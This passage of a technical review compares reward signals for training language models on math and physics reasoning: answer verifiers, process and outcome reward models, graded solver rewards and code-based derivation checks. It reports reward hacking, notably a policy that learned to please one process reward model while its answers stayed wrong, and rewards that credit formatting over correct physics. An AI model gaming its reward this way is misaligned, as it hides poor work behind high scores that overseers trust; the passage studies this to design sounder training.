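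A miracle step is a more serious flaw than a skipped condition because it leaves no argument at all, whereas the student could often fill in the condition. Mang and colleagues suspect that the model often recalled a memorized answer when it wrote a miracle step. They had it answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. The right answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other flaws. This is a correlation, and the model could also have narrowed down the answer in other ways.

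They also gave stronger models 32 problems, chosen so that every right answer from their small model had flawed reasoning. GPT-5's reasoning was flawed in four of its 29 right answers and o4-mini's in 12 of its 25, with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 in between. Because of how the problems were chosen, one should expect much lower rates on ordinary problems.

Models can also produce flawed traces without being rewarded for answers. Puduppully and colleagues trained their main model only on valid traces. On problems no harder than those in training, right answers almost always came with valid traces, but on the hardest new problems, 31.6% of right answers came with invalid traces. More than half of these invalid traces looked well formed and had correct arithmetic but used the wrong quantities. For example, a step might add the number of manatees in a marsh instead of the number of salivary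 glands in a manatee, and the answer would still be right because both numbers are 21. Finding such errors after RLVR therefore doesn't show that the reward caused them.

Current models do much better on physics. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), for which physicists re-graded final answers, reports that leading models have nearly saturated several physics benchmarks. Yeadon and colleagues also examined the steps. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered 79 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard problems. Of the 237 solutions, 154 had the right answer, and 24 of those contained a false step.

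Most of the false steps were harmless. Eight were in lines of attack that the model abandoned or later repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were calculation errors too small to change the answer. The argument for the answer failed in only two solutions. One question asked, in part, whether a resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down when the player attaches a mute. The model answered "down" because the amplitude decreases, but amplitude is a different quantity. The answer was correct, but the real reason is that the mute adds mass.

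Some of the labels are uncertain. Physicists and AI models located the errors separately, and when both found an error, they chose the same step only about half the time, so the lead author had to settle many cases. The reviewers also knew the right answers, which could have made subtle errors easier to overlook. The models wrote these numbered solutions on request, so the text may be tidier than the reasoning behind it.

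Even so, the counts are a rough check on the assumption in Wen and colleagues' theorem. All 130 solutions without a false step had the right answer, as expected, since a wrong answer is itself a false step. Of the 107 solutions with a false step, 24 (22%) had the right answer. Of the 85 solutions whose main argument failed, only 2 (about 2%) did. So invalid reasoning rarely earned a reward on these questions. But Yeadon and colleagues had excluded multiple-choice questions to make guessing harder, and a flawed argument would reach the right answer more often on problems with few possible answers.

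## What do learned reward models and step-by-step supervision add, and what do they cost?

A program that checks only the final answer can't penalize a flawed step in a solution that reaches the right answer. A learned reward model might penalize it, because it reads the whole solution, but training a policy on its scores risks reward hacking.

### Where the labels come from

An outcome reward model estimates the probability that a solution's final answer is correct. Developers sample many solutions from a policy, compare each final answer with the stored one, and train the model to predict from the solution's text whether the two match (*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, 2024). The trained model can also score solutions to problems with no stored answer.

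A process reward model receives the question, the steps so far and the next step, and estimates whether that step is correct. Its training labels can come from three sources.

People can mark which steps of a solution are correct. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to find the first major mistake in each solution, meaning a step that gives incorrect information or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. They counted every earlier step as correct, and the mistake and every later step as incorrect. After removing unreliable annotations, they had 9,856 labels from 1,560 solutions.

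A program can instead estimate each step's label by generating several continuations from that step and counting how many reach the right answer. *LeanPRM* (2026) lists Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM as systems that work this way, with OmegaPRM using a tree search to produce labels on a larger scale. No person has to label the steps, but labelling one ten-step solution with eight completions per step takes 80 completions.

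The third option is to infer the step labels from outcomes. Developers train a model on whole solutions marked right or wrong, using a built-in assumption about how the steps determine the result. The model must then estimate which steps were responsible for that result.

### A wrong step with a right answer

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *PRIME*, give a very short example of flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer. The question asks for the area of a circle with a radius of 2. Written as three steps, the solution is:

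1. The radius is 2.
2. The area of a circle is 2πr.
3. The area is 2π × 2 = 4π.

Step 2 gives the formula for the circumference, 2πr, instead of the area, πr². Both formulas give 4π when the radius is 2, but with a radius of 3 they would give 6π and 9π.

The table shows what each signal would return for this solution if it matched its training labels perfectly.

| Signal | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Whole solution |
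|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic verifier | – | – | – | 1 |
| Outcome reward model | – | – | – | 1 |
| Process model, labels from people | correct | wrong | wrong | – |
| Process model, labels from completions | correct | correct | correct | – |
| Process model, labels inferred from outcomes | correct | correct | correct | – |

Only the human labels identify the error. Completions from step 2 would usually multiply 2π by 2 and get the right answer, so the wrong formula would get a high score. Inference from outcomes starts from the fact that the answer was right, which gives no basis for marking any step wrong.

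A real model may do better than its labels on this solution. An outcome model trained on circles of many sizes will learn that 2πr usually leads to a wrong answer, and it may give the formula a low score even here. Similarly, Uesato and colleagues found that their outcome model's predictions agreed more closely with human judgments of the steps than with the answer labels it was trained on, although they caution that this may be specific to their dataset.

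### The comparisons from 2022 to 2024

Uesato and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on the school math word problems in GSM8K. They measured how often the final answer was wrong, and how often a right answer came with at least one wrong step. Some runs began by imitating GSM8K's worked solutions, which the researchers count as a form of process supervision. At test time, the model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and the researchers selected one by majority vote or with a reward model.

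| Imitated worked solutions first | Reward in training | Selection | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Right answer | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| No | Right answer | Outcome model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| No | Outcome model | Outcome model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Yes | None | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Yes | Right answer | Outcome model | 14.2% | 3.7% |
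| Yes | Outcome model | Outcome model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Yes | Process model | Process model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Rewarding right answers and imitating worked solutions led to similar rates of wrong answers (23.5% and 22.3%), but the model trained by imitation made far fewer reasoning errors. The researchers conclude that keeping reasoning errors low requires either feedback on the reasoning steps or a reward model that emulates such feedback.

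The table gives less support to step labels in particular. Among the runs that began with worked solutions and used a reward model, the one with step labels did no better than the others. In the runs without worked solutions, replacing the answer check with an outcome model cut reasoning errors from 12.4% to 5.5% without any step labels. The error rates are also imprecise, because annotators often disagreed. The 12.4% would be 2.1% if an error counted only when both annotators saw it, and 22.8% if one annotator was enough.

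Lightman and colleagues found a clearer advantage for step labels in 2023, with a stronger model, harder problems and many more labels. They used their reward models only to choose among finished solutions, not for reinforcement learning on the model that wrote them. When a process model chose, the system solved 78% of a representative set of MATH problems. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), a survey of ways to improve existing models, puts the gain over outcome supervision at about 8% and notes the significant cost of the human labor.

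Lightman and colleagues think the two studies are compatible. In their own data, a process model with few step labels did about as well as an outcome model with many answer labels, which is similar to Uesato and colleagues' result. As the number of step labels grew, the process model did better than the outcome model.

Repeated completion was a cheaper way to get those numbers, but the results were disappointing. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) report in *Rewarding Progress* that process models trained on automatic labels had improved on outcome models by only 1–2%. They argue that these models measured the wrong quantity: the chance of success after a step, which depends partly on how well the solution was already going. In one of their examples, a step that lowers the chance of success by 0.05 outscores a step that raises it by 0.20, because the first step started from a better position.

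They therefore reward a step by its advantage, which is how much it changes the chance of success. They measure the advantage for a separate model, the prover, which tries to complete the solution. Measuring it for the policy itself would add nothing, because ordinary training on outcomes already credits steps by the policy's own advantage, on average.

The prover must be neither too weak nor too strong. Suppose a model finishes the problem 30% of the time after a good step and 5% of the time after a bad one. One way to make a stronger prover is to give it K attempts and count a success if any of them works:

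| Attempts K | Success after the good step | Success after the bad step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 5% | 25 points |
| 4 | 76% | 19% | 57 points |
| 32 | nearly 100% | 81% | 19 points |

With 32 attempts, the prover can recover from most bad steps, so its success rate is less informative about them. When Setlur and colleagues used such scores to guide a search for solutions, four attempts worked better than two or 32.

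In reinforcement learning on MATH, adding the progress reward raised accuracy by more than 7% over an outcome model alone and reached the same accuracy with about a sixth as many samples. A 2-billion-parameter prover worked best even for a 9-billion-parameter policy. These results are good evidence that step feedback can speed up learning, but the reward measures progress towards the answer rather than whether each step is valid. In the circle problem, writing down the wrong formula might well raise the prover's chance of reaching 4π.

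DeepSeek's researchers still avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks when they trained DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, because of reward hacking and the resources needed for retraining. Both objections also apply to process reward models.

### Three results from 2026

Developers can score steps without a learned judge if they have worked solutions to compare them with. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K with GRPO. A program compared each calculation the model wrote with those in the reference solution. The step reward was the share of the model's steps that matched, minus a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. Other runs used a binary reward for the answer, or a weighted mixture of the two rewards.

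| Reward | Right answers (1,319 problems) | Valid traces (45 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.1% | 56% |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1% | 60% |
| 50% steps, 50% answer | 57.4% | – |
| 10% steps, 90% answer | 49.3% | – |
| Answer only | 53.8% | 40% |

Rewarding steps gave a ten-point advantage in answer accuracy, which is large for a test of 1,319 problems. In the detailed results, about 10 of 45 traces were valid for the run rewarded on steps alone, compared with 18 for the run rewarded on answers, although the abstract credits step rewards with more valid traces. The steps-only run also produced the longest solutions, averaging about six more steps than the reference, and they often contained contradictions. Adding a small reward for the answer seems to have fixed this with little loss of accuracy, although 45 problems are too few to be sure.

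The gains also weren't steady, since a 10% weight on steps did worse than no weight. Palandye and colleagues suggest that the two rewards conflicted, but chance differences between training runs could also explain the drop.

Wang and colleagues took a stricter approach in *PRIME*. Human annotators had found that 17% of a varied sample of model responses to science and mathematics questions had a right answer but a flawed derivation. To discourage such responses, the researchers gave a reward of 1 only if the answer was right and a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, also judged the derivation sound. They compared this reward with one in which the same judge checked only the answer. The judge was an existing model following written instructions, not a process model trained on step labels.

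| Test | 8B, answer only | 8B, answer and derivation | 14B, answer only | 14B, answer and derivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 21.0% | 29.6% | 28.9% | 37.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 18.7% | 22.4% | 21.6% | 30.7% |
| MATH-500 | 83.2% | 86.4% | 85.0% | 91.2% |
| SuperGPQA | 26.9% | 31.0% | 41.3% | 31.6% |
| Average of seven tests | 37.1% | 41.7% | 43.2% | 47.1% |

The stricter reward improved every score except the larger model's on SuperGPQA, a broad test of graduate-level knowledge, where accuracy fell by almost ten points. The other scores rose even though the judge caught only 46% of the flawed derivations that reached right answers in *PRIME*'s own collection of solutions. That figure probably understates the judge's usual ability, because the collection includes only solutions on which this same judge gave inconsistent verdicts over eight tries.

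Training with better judges generally produced better models. Across five judges, the judges' accuracy on the *PRIME* collection explained more than 92% of the variation in the trained models' average scores. However, five data points are few for a correlation, and judges that check derivations well also tend to check answers well.

In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) infer step labels from outcomes, so the labels don't have to be supplied. They contrast three ways to assign credit. Uniform credit penalizes every step of a failed solution equally. Repeated completion scores a step by the completions that follow it, which can make the actual error hard to locate. Their own method assumes that a solution is wrong if and only if at least one step is wrong, so the step that seems most likely to be wrong should determine the score.

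Their model estimates a probability p_t that the solution contains an error by step t. It then combines these into one estimate for the whole solution:

estimate = Σ w_t · p_t, where w_t is proportional to e^(p_t / α).

The weights w_t sum to 1, and suspicious steps get more weight. If the three probabilities are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the plain average is 0.4. The estimate is 0.54 when α is 1 and 0.87 when α is 0.2. Training compares this estimate with whether the final answer was right.

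Taking the largest probability would follow the rule exactly, but it failed in practice. By the last step, the model has read the entire solution, so it learned to predict the result from that step alone and gave meaningless scores to the earlier ones. This made it an outcome model again. The weighted sum uses the scores from every step.

Jia and colleagues tested their model on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or confirm that there is none. The score balances accuracy on flawed and sound solutions. With the same 7-billion-parameter starting model, their method scored 40.2, compared with 27.8 for Math-Shepherd's labels and 38.1 for the best alternative. They acknowledge that it still trails models trained on human step labels.

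One of their control experiments suggests why. They took human-labelled solutions and told the model only whether each solution contained a wrong step. With α tuned, the model performed nearly as well as one trained on every step label. So a label for the whole solution can be enough to locate errors, if it reflects whether the reasoning is correct. A right final answer is a poorer label because it also marks the circle solution as free of errors.

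### How learned scores go wrong

Even good reward models make mistakes, and training can magnify them. *BioPRM* (2026) notes that researchers have extended process reward models to science and medicine, but that two benchmarks, ProcessBench and PRMBench, have exposed their limits. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that a process reward model is itself a learned verifier, so it brings back the risk of reward gaming that checking with programs had removed. An alternative is to check the steps with programs.

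In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in two ways. It scored 39.8% on MATH-500 when trained with GRPO and a program's verdict, but 14.2% when the only reward was the product of a process model's step scores. During training on hard problems, the step scores rose quickly while the share of right answers stayed almost flat.

A second process model then scored the outputs on those problems. The policy trained on step scores averaged 0.51 from the process model used in its training but only 0.03 from the second. It had apparently learned to score well with the first model in particular. One of its solutions had neatly numbered steps and locally plausible reasoning but contained a basic error and reached the wrong answer.

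Learned judges also undervalue some correct solutions. Agrawal and colleagues found that step scores matched correctness fairly well on MATH-500, but many correct solutions to harder problems got low scores. A policy rewarded on those scores would learn to avoid some of the correct solutions it already produces.

Correct solutions that use unusual methods are particularly at risk of being marked down. Suppose a shop sells three packs of four pens at $2 a pen. The reference solution calculates 3 × 4 = 12 pens and then 12 × $2 = $24. A student could also calculate 4 × $2 = $8 per pack and then 3 × $8 = $24. If the program in Palandye and colleagues' study compared these line by line, it would reject the first step of the second method, and the solution would earn half the reward. An answer checker would give both methods a 1. A learned judge has no fixed reference to match, but it could have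 a similar bias if nearly all its training solutions used one method.

In general, rewarding reasoning for how it looks can also make it less informative about what the model is actually doing.

The compute that learned reward models need is easy to overlook. In *PRIME*, a judge with about 120 billion parameters evaluated solutions from policies with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters. A process model also needs the solution divided into steps, and if it is divided poorly, credit can go to the wrong text.

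### Letting the verdict dominate

Several methods use a learned score without letting it override the program's result. They differ mainly in how they handle groups of rollouts that contain both right and wrong answers.

Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, call their method PROGRS. It combines each rollout's step scores into a single score S and adds this to the usual advantage from the verifier:

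total advantage = advantage from the verdict + λ · S,

where λ sets the weight of the learned score. For wrong rollouts, the method first subtracts the average S of all the wrong rollouts in the group. Their adjusted scores then average zero, so a learned score can rank wrong answers against one another but can't reward them as a class.

One of their examples shows why this matters. The task is to find the largest value of

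(wx + xy + yz) / (w² + x² + y² + z²)

for positive numbers. The right answer is (1 + √5)/4, or about 0.81. The model assumed that all four numbers were equal and got 0.75. Its reasoning was fluent and earned a process score of 0.736, while the wrong solutions in its group averaged 0.643.

Suppose two of eight rollouts in the group are right and λ is 1. The verdict gives each wrong rollout an advantage of −0.58. Adding the raw score would raise the advantage to +0.16, so training would make the wrong solution more likely. After centering, the score is 0.093 and the total is −0.48.

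With a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and eight rollouts per problem, PROGRS scored 74.9% on MATH-500. Training on verdicts alone scored 68.4% with eight rollouts and 69.7% with 16. Without centering, PROGRS scored 67.8%, no better than training on verdicts alone. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, PROGRS led on MATH-500 by 81.5% to 77.3%, but the best run on verdicts alone led on the 2023 AMC by 66% to 57%. The comparison counts rollouts but not the compute needed to run a 7-billion-parameter process model on all of them.

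*VeriGate* uses ordinary GRPO, without the learned score, when a group contains both right and wrong answers. It uses the process model only when every rollout is wrong. With the smaller policy, this happened for 45.6% of MATH problems before training. In those groups, each step gets credit for its own score plus the scores of all later steps, relative to the average for the group. A high-scoring step therefore gets less credit if the steps after it score poorly.

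If each step's reward is the sum of its own score and all later scores, early steps and long solutions have a built-in advantage. In a ten-step solution where every step scores 0.9, the first step gets 9.0 and the last gets 0.9, although they are equally good.

With the smaller policy, *VeriGate* scored 41.6% on MATH-500, compared with 39.8% for GRPO. When *VeriGate* used step scores for every group, it scored 34.0%. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, the gain over GRPO was less than one percentage point. The abstract reports average improvements of about 20% and 12% for the two policies, but these are relative gains and come mainly from a few tests with low scores. For example, the smaller policy rose from 15.1% to 27.7% on the AMC.

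*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) presents HERO, a method that uses a reward model to score whole answers but confines those scores to separate bands for right and wrong outputs. If the bands extend 0.05 either side of 0 and 1, the wrong outputs in a group get rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and the right ones between 0.95 and 1.05. A wrong output therefore can't get a higher reward than a right one, however highly the reward model scores it. HERO also gives more weight to problems on which the learned scores vary widely.

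| Method | Group with right and wrong answers | Group with only wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| PROGRS | Verdict plus centered scores | Scores rank the rollouts |
| VeriGate | Verdict only | Scores credit individual steps |
| HERO | Verdict, with scores ranking within each band | Scores rank the rollouts |

HERO averaged 62.0% on four mathematics tests with a 4-billion-parameter policy, compared with 58.3% for the verifier alone and 56.4% for the reward model alone. Ranking the wrong answers helped more than ranking the right ones. This fits the idea that much of the benefit comes from groups in which the verifier gives every answer the same score. But in those groups the narrow bands do little to limit the effect of the reward model's errors. GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within each group, so differences of a few hundredths between wrong answers can produce a full-strength update,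 and nothing corrects that update if the reward model ranked the answers badly.

The gains from a learned score in these methods depended on limiting where the score could have an effect. *Tulu 3* did worse when it added a learned score to the verdict, and Tao and colleagues found that simple addition made training unstable.

### When each signal has done better

A symbolic verifier's verdict has been a better reward than a learned reward model's score when the verifier is accurate and the model being trained sometimes succeeds. The verifier's errors are also safer, because it tends to reject right answers rather than accept wrong ones. On 750 responses to problems with awkward answer formats, Tao and colleagues' best rule-based checker accepted 68% of the right answers and none of the wrong ones. A reward model with a low threshold accepted 92% of the right answers but also 46% of the wrong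 ones.

Missed answers can outweigh that advantage. Tao and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter policy only on problems whose answers are hard to check. With the verifier alone as the reward, the policy averaged 47.4% on the four mathematics tests, slightly below its 48.2% before reinforcement learning. It averaged 55.1% with the reward model alone and 56.8% with HERO.

Step feedback has helped most where whole solutions rarely succeed, as with *VeriGate*'s all-wrong groups and Palandye and colleagues' very small model. It has also helped in choosing among finished solutions when there is no stored answer for a program to check them against. A learned score can also be used to decide when to give no answer. Uesato and colleagues had their system decline the 30% of questions on which it was least confident, which cut its error rate on the rest to 2.7%.

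The evidence that these signals make the reasoning itself sounder is much weaker. *PRIME*, PROGRS and HERO report mainly whether answers are right, and *VeriGate* relies on another learned model to assess the steps. Uesato and colleagues had people check the steps and found that an outcome model trained only on answer labels did about as well as a process model.

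## Can programs check more than the final answer?

The beam checker gives no credit for an answer that is close but wrong, and it does not check the equations behind an answer. Both limits are avoidable, because a program can also measure how far off an answer is, test other features of a response, run the derivation as code, or check every inference in a formal proof.

### Rewarding accuracy by degrees

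Many scientific problems have no exact answer to compare with. A partial differential equation describes how a quantity such as temperature varies over space and time. Engineers usually solve these equations approximately, with a program that divides space and time into small steps. Two such programs can run without errors and still differ a thousandfold in accuracy.

Cai, Utkarsh and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics*, trained language models to write these programs. Their verifier grades each one in four steps:

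1. It runs the program on a hidden problem with its own grid, starting conditions and physical constants.
2. If the program crashes or returns output of the wrong shape or with infinite values, the reward is zero.
3. Otherwise, it measures the error, which is the typical distance between the program's output and a reference solution, relative to the size of the solution.
4. It gives a reward of e^(−error / 0.05).

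An error of 0.1% earns 0.98, 1% earns 0.82, and 20% earns 0.02. The full reward also includes a factor for how well the output satisfies the equation, compared with the reference solution.

This formula gives the average result of many pass/fail tests with different tolerances. If a tolerance is drawn at random from an exponential distribution with an average of 5%, and a program passes when its error is within that tolerance, its chance of passing is exactly e^(−error / 0.05). The graded reward involves no learned judgement, and it gives GRPO something to compare when every program in a group runs.

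The untrained 7-billion-parameter model almost never wrote an accurate program, so Cai and colleagues first trained it to imitate existing solvers for eight kinds of equation. They then compared two rewards. The first gave 1 to any program that ran and returned valid output, and the second multiplied that score by the accuracy factor. In the results below, a program succeeds if its error is at most 1%.

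| | Seen equations, running only | Seen equations, running and accuracy | Unseen equations, running only | Unseen equations, running and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Pass@8 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Median error, best of eight | 0.10% | 0.06% | 18% | 13% |

The graded reward did better on every measure. On the ten unseen equations, it raised the share of programs that ran from 29% to 45%, although both rewards required programs to run. But the samples are small. The model wrote eight programs per equation, so the pass@1 scores on unseen equations correspond to roughly two and eight successes out of 80.

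The comparison is also limited evidence about grading, because the binary reward never tested accuracy. A reward of 1 for an error under 1% would have been closer to RLVR as used in mathematics. Without that run, it is unclear whether the benefit comes from grading the error or just from checking it.

Learning to solve new equations was uneven. After training with the full reward, the 7-billion-parameter model could solve the heat equation and an equation that combines flow, reaction and diffusion, both of which the version trained only by imitation had failed to solve in eight attempts. But it could no longer solve a simpler one-dimensional equation with only flow and diffusion, which the imitation-only version had solved in a third of the test cases. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the success rate on unseen equations rose from 0.14 to 0.21 with one attempt (pass@1) but fell from 0.60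 to 0.50 with eight attempts (pass@8).

A graded reward also depends on the quality of the reference solution. For an equation describing steady flow through porous material, the trained 7-billion-parameter model wrote a program whose error against the reference was about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵, the size of a computer's rounding error. The reference is an approximation, so the program had almost certainly reproduced that approximation rather than the true solution. When Cai and colleagues tested this kind of approximation on a smooth problem with a known answer, using a 32-by-32 grid, its error was about 3 × 10⁻⁴. A program that used a more accurate method would therefore get a slightly lower reward than one that copied the reference's method.

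### Points for units and fractions

Yang (2026), in *Physics-R1*, tried another way of giving partial credit. He trained an 8-billion-parameter model on physics problems, many of them with diagrams, and compared two rewards. The binary reward is 1 if the boxed answer is the right letter, a number within 1% of the stored one, or an equivalent formula. The other reward has five parts:

| Feature of the response | Points |
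|---|---|
| The answer is right | 1 |
| There is an answer in a box | 0.10 |
| The text contains units, and the software recognizes all of them | 0.15 |
| The text contains a fraction that the software can parse | 0.20 |
| The answer violates conservation of energy or momentum by more than 5% | −0.25 |

The total can't exceed 1, and the penalty applies only to problems with the necessary data. A right answer normally earns the maximum by itself, so the other parts mostly rank wrong answers. A response can earn 0.45 without any correct physics. The units test checks that the software recognizes the unit, not that the unit suits the quantity, so a force in kilograms would pass.

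Yang illustrates the effect with eight rollouts on a problem whose answer is 19.6 newtons. Four are right and get a reward of 1 under either system. The table shows the other four, with advantages calculated using GRPO's formula. (The advantages that Yang prints differ slightly but put the rollouts in the same order.)

| Final answer | What the text contains | Binary advantage | Five-part reward | Five-part advantage |
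|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42.0 | Units and a fraction | −1.00 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| 42.0 | A fraction | −1.00 | 0.30 | −0.83 |
| 19.8 | Units | −1.00 | 0.25 | −0.96 |
| None | Rambling | −1.00 | 0 | −1.59 |

The near miss of 19.8 comes from an arithmetic slip, yet training penalizes it twice as heavily as the neatly formatted 42.0. The model therefore learns to include units and fractions, which is much easier than learning physics. According to Yang, the five-part reward changed the order of 14.3% of rollout pairs within groups, and 87% of those changes were among wrong answers.

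The next table compares the two rewards after 60 training steps from the same random seed. A language model graded the answers to these open-ended questions.

| Test | Before training | Five-part reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysReason | 23.9% | 23.3% | 32.2% |
| PhysUniBench | 35.3% | 37.7% | 37.0% |
| OlympiadBench, physics | 39.3% | 40.5% | 45.4% |
| PhysOlym-A | 8.0% | 19.2% | 25.6% |

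The binary reward was clearly better on three tests and about equal on the fourth. On multiple-choice questions, the five-part reward led by at most 0.6 points.

Yang trained with the binary reward on two more seeds, which gives some idea of how much scores vary by chance. Scores on PhysReason had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across the three runs, so the 8.9-point gap is weak evidence. On OlympiadBench and PhysOlym-A, the standard deviations were only 1.5 and 1.7 points, so the gaps of 4.9 and 6.4 points are more convincing. However, Yang trained with the five-part reward only once. Yang also didn't test its parts separately, so it isn't clear which of them lowered the scores.

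These results are compatible with the benefit of grading solvers by their error. A program can reach a low error on hidden problems only by solving the equation well, or at least as well as the reference does. Units and fractions are common in good solutions, but a model can also add them to a bad one. If the reward for the eight rollouts were e^(−error / 0.05), the answer 19.8 would earn 0.82 and both answers of 42.0 would earn almost nothing.

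The two rewards also combine their parts differently. Cai and colleagues multiply the parts, so code that runs without errors earns nothing unless its output is also accurate. Yang's five-part reward adds them, so a response can earn points for good form even if its answer is wrong. Yang's binary reward checked whether the answer was right, while the one in the solver study checked only whether the code ran. In both studies, the reward that depended more closely on a correct result performed better.

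Grading by error wouldn't suit every exact problem, though. On the beam with supports at 0.1L and L and a load of 13P at 0.55L, the template gives 13P × 0.55 = 7.15P instead of 6.5P, an error of 10%. The formula for solvers would give this answer a reward of 0.14. If the left support were at 0.01L instead, the error would be under 1% and the reward about 0.85, although the method would be just as wrong. Closeness is a good measure of quality when every method is an approximation, but in elementary mechanics a wrong method can come close to the right answer by coincidence.

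### Running the derivation as code

A program has to examine the derivation to tell directly whether a method is right. *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this by turning the derivation into code and testing whether the code's results obey physical laws.

In one of their problems, a spring launches a small charged ball of mass m along a smooth horizontal surface from A to B, and the ball reaches B at speed √(gR). It then follows a smooth quarter-circle rail of radius R up to a point O, which is R to the right of B and R above it. From B onwards, an electric force of √2 · mg pushes the ball up and to the right at 45 degrees. One part of the problem is to find the ball's speed at O.

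The electric force has a horizontal part of mg and an upward part of mg, which cancels gravity. The rail does no work, because it always pushes at right angles to the motion. The only net work comes from the horizontal force mg acting over a horizontal distance R, so

½ m v² − ½ m (gR) = mgR,

which gives v = √(3gR).

In one attempt, the model listed all the forces correctly and noted that the vertical ones cancel. But it left out the work done by the horizontal force, so it concluded that the ball's kinetic energy doesn't change and answered √(gR).

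The checking works as follows:

1. The model describes the physical setup and then writes its derivation in pseudocode, a structured text halfway between prose and a program.
2. A small language model translates the pseudocode into Python and matches the variable names to those that the checker expects.
3. The checker runs the code and applies a set of tests, about seven per attempt on average.
4. The reward for the derivation is the share of tests that it passes.

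The tests are of three kinds. The first checks physical laws. Here, the change in kinetic energy should be mgR, but the wrong attempt gives zero and fails. The second checks whether the results agree with one another. The wrong attempt passes because its path for the ball after O, y² = 2Rx, follows correctly from its wrong speed. The third changes an input and runs the code again. If R grows by 10%, the speed should grow by a factor of √1.1. The wrong attempt passes this too, because its speed, √(gR), grows in the same proportion as the correct speed, √(3gR).

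A language model writes these tests from 147 templates of physical laws, which Yang and colleagues extracted from the reference solutions to PhysReason, a set of physics problems. The model uses each training problem's reference solution to fit the templates to that problem. Writing checkers for all 1,080 training problems cost $5.35.

The full reward also scores the final answer and the description of the setup. A right answer counts for 20%, and the tests and the description count for 40% each. To score the description, GPT-4o mini lists the laws, quantities and assumptions in it and in a reference description, and a program measures how much the two lists overlap.

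The table below gives results for an 8-billion-parameter model. A score is the average share of a problem's sub-questions that the model answered correctly.

| Reward | PhysReason | PHYSICS |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 30.0% | 18.5% |
| Right answers only | 32.8% | 19.2% |
| Best score from a language model judge | 37.1% | 23.8% |
| Setup and answers | 44.0% | 25.1% |
| Tests and answers | 45.3% | 25.7% |
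| Setup, tests and answers | 47.9% | 29.0% |

The test sets contain only 120 and 99 problems, but the result on PhysReason held up when the researchers repeated the full training. Three runs averaged 48.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. Two other models, with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters, also did best with the full reward. The gains were smallest on the hardest problems, where the 8-billion-parameter model scored 23.9% with the full reward and 20.6% with the best judge.

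Part of the improvement came from the examples the model imitated before reinforcement learning. Most runs used ordinary worked solutions, but the runs with the new rewards used the same solutions rewritten as a setup followed by pseudocode. When Yang and colleagues skipped this stage, the model trained with the full reward scored only 37.3% on PhysReason, compared with 31.4% for one rewarded by a judge that could see the reference solution. The rewritten examples weren't enough by themselves either, since a model trained on them and then rewarded by that judge scored 32.9%. Perhaps the examples and the tests work best together, because the model can't get much reward from the tests until it writes pseudocode that runs. The researchers didn't combine the rewritten examples with a reward for answers alone, so the 12.5-point advantage of rewarding tests and answers over rewarding answers alone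 probably overstates the tests' contribution.

The tests did give the model more to learn from. When only the answers were rewarded, 29.9% of groups of eight rollouts had identical rewards and so produced no update. Adding the tests cut this to 9.3%. Among rollouts in which every answer was wrong, 64.1% still received some reward for the derivation.

Whether those points are deserved depends on how accurate the tests are. When the answers were right and the code ran, 89.7% of derivations got full marks and 4.9% got none. The researchers put the false positive rate at 15.8%. About a fifth of all rollouts got zero, mostly because the translated code crashed or its variables couldn't be matched to the checker's.

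Two of their examples show how the errors arise. In a problem about a gas, the model correctly defined work as work done on the gas, while the checker used work done by the gas. The signs were opposite, so the derivation failed four of nine tests although every answer was right. In a problem about an electric circuit, the code computed the bandwidth correctly, but the model wrote it as R/(2L) instead of R/L in its final answer. The derivation passed every test because the checker examined only the code's results, so checking the derivation does not replace checking the answer.

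The tests are exact, but learned models decide what they are applied to. A translator could fix a mistake in the pseudocode, or introduce one, before the checker runs. A language model also chooses which laws to test, and it needs a reference solution to do so. The whole system is therefore not strictly a symbolic verifier, although it relies much less on a learned model than it would if a model judged the entire solution. The final evaluation graded only answers, so it doesn't show how much sounder the derivations became.

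### Proofs that a program can check completely

A derivation can also start from a wrong premise. In another attempt at the ball problem, a model placed B higher than A, although the problem says that the surface between them is horizontal. Every later step could follow from that premise and still be useless. Yang and colleagues criticize LogicReward, a method that checks each step with a theorem prover, because it judges the steps only against the premises that the model has adopted.

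In a formal proof language such as Lean, developers can fix the premises in advance. The statement to be proved is code that lists every assumption and the conclusion. The model has to write a proof, also in code, and a small program called the kernel checks that each inference follows from the assumptions, the definitions and theorems already proved. If any inference fails, the kernel rejects the proof.

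The rule for the right-hand support of a beam could be stated like this:

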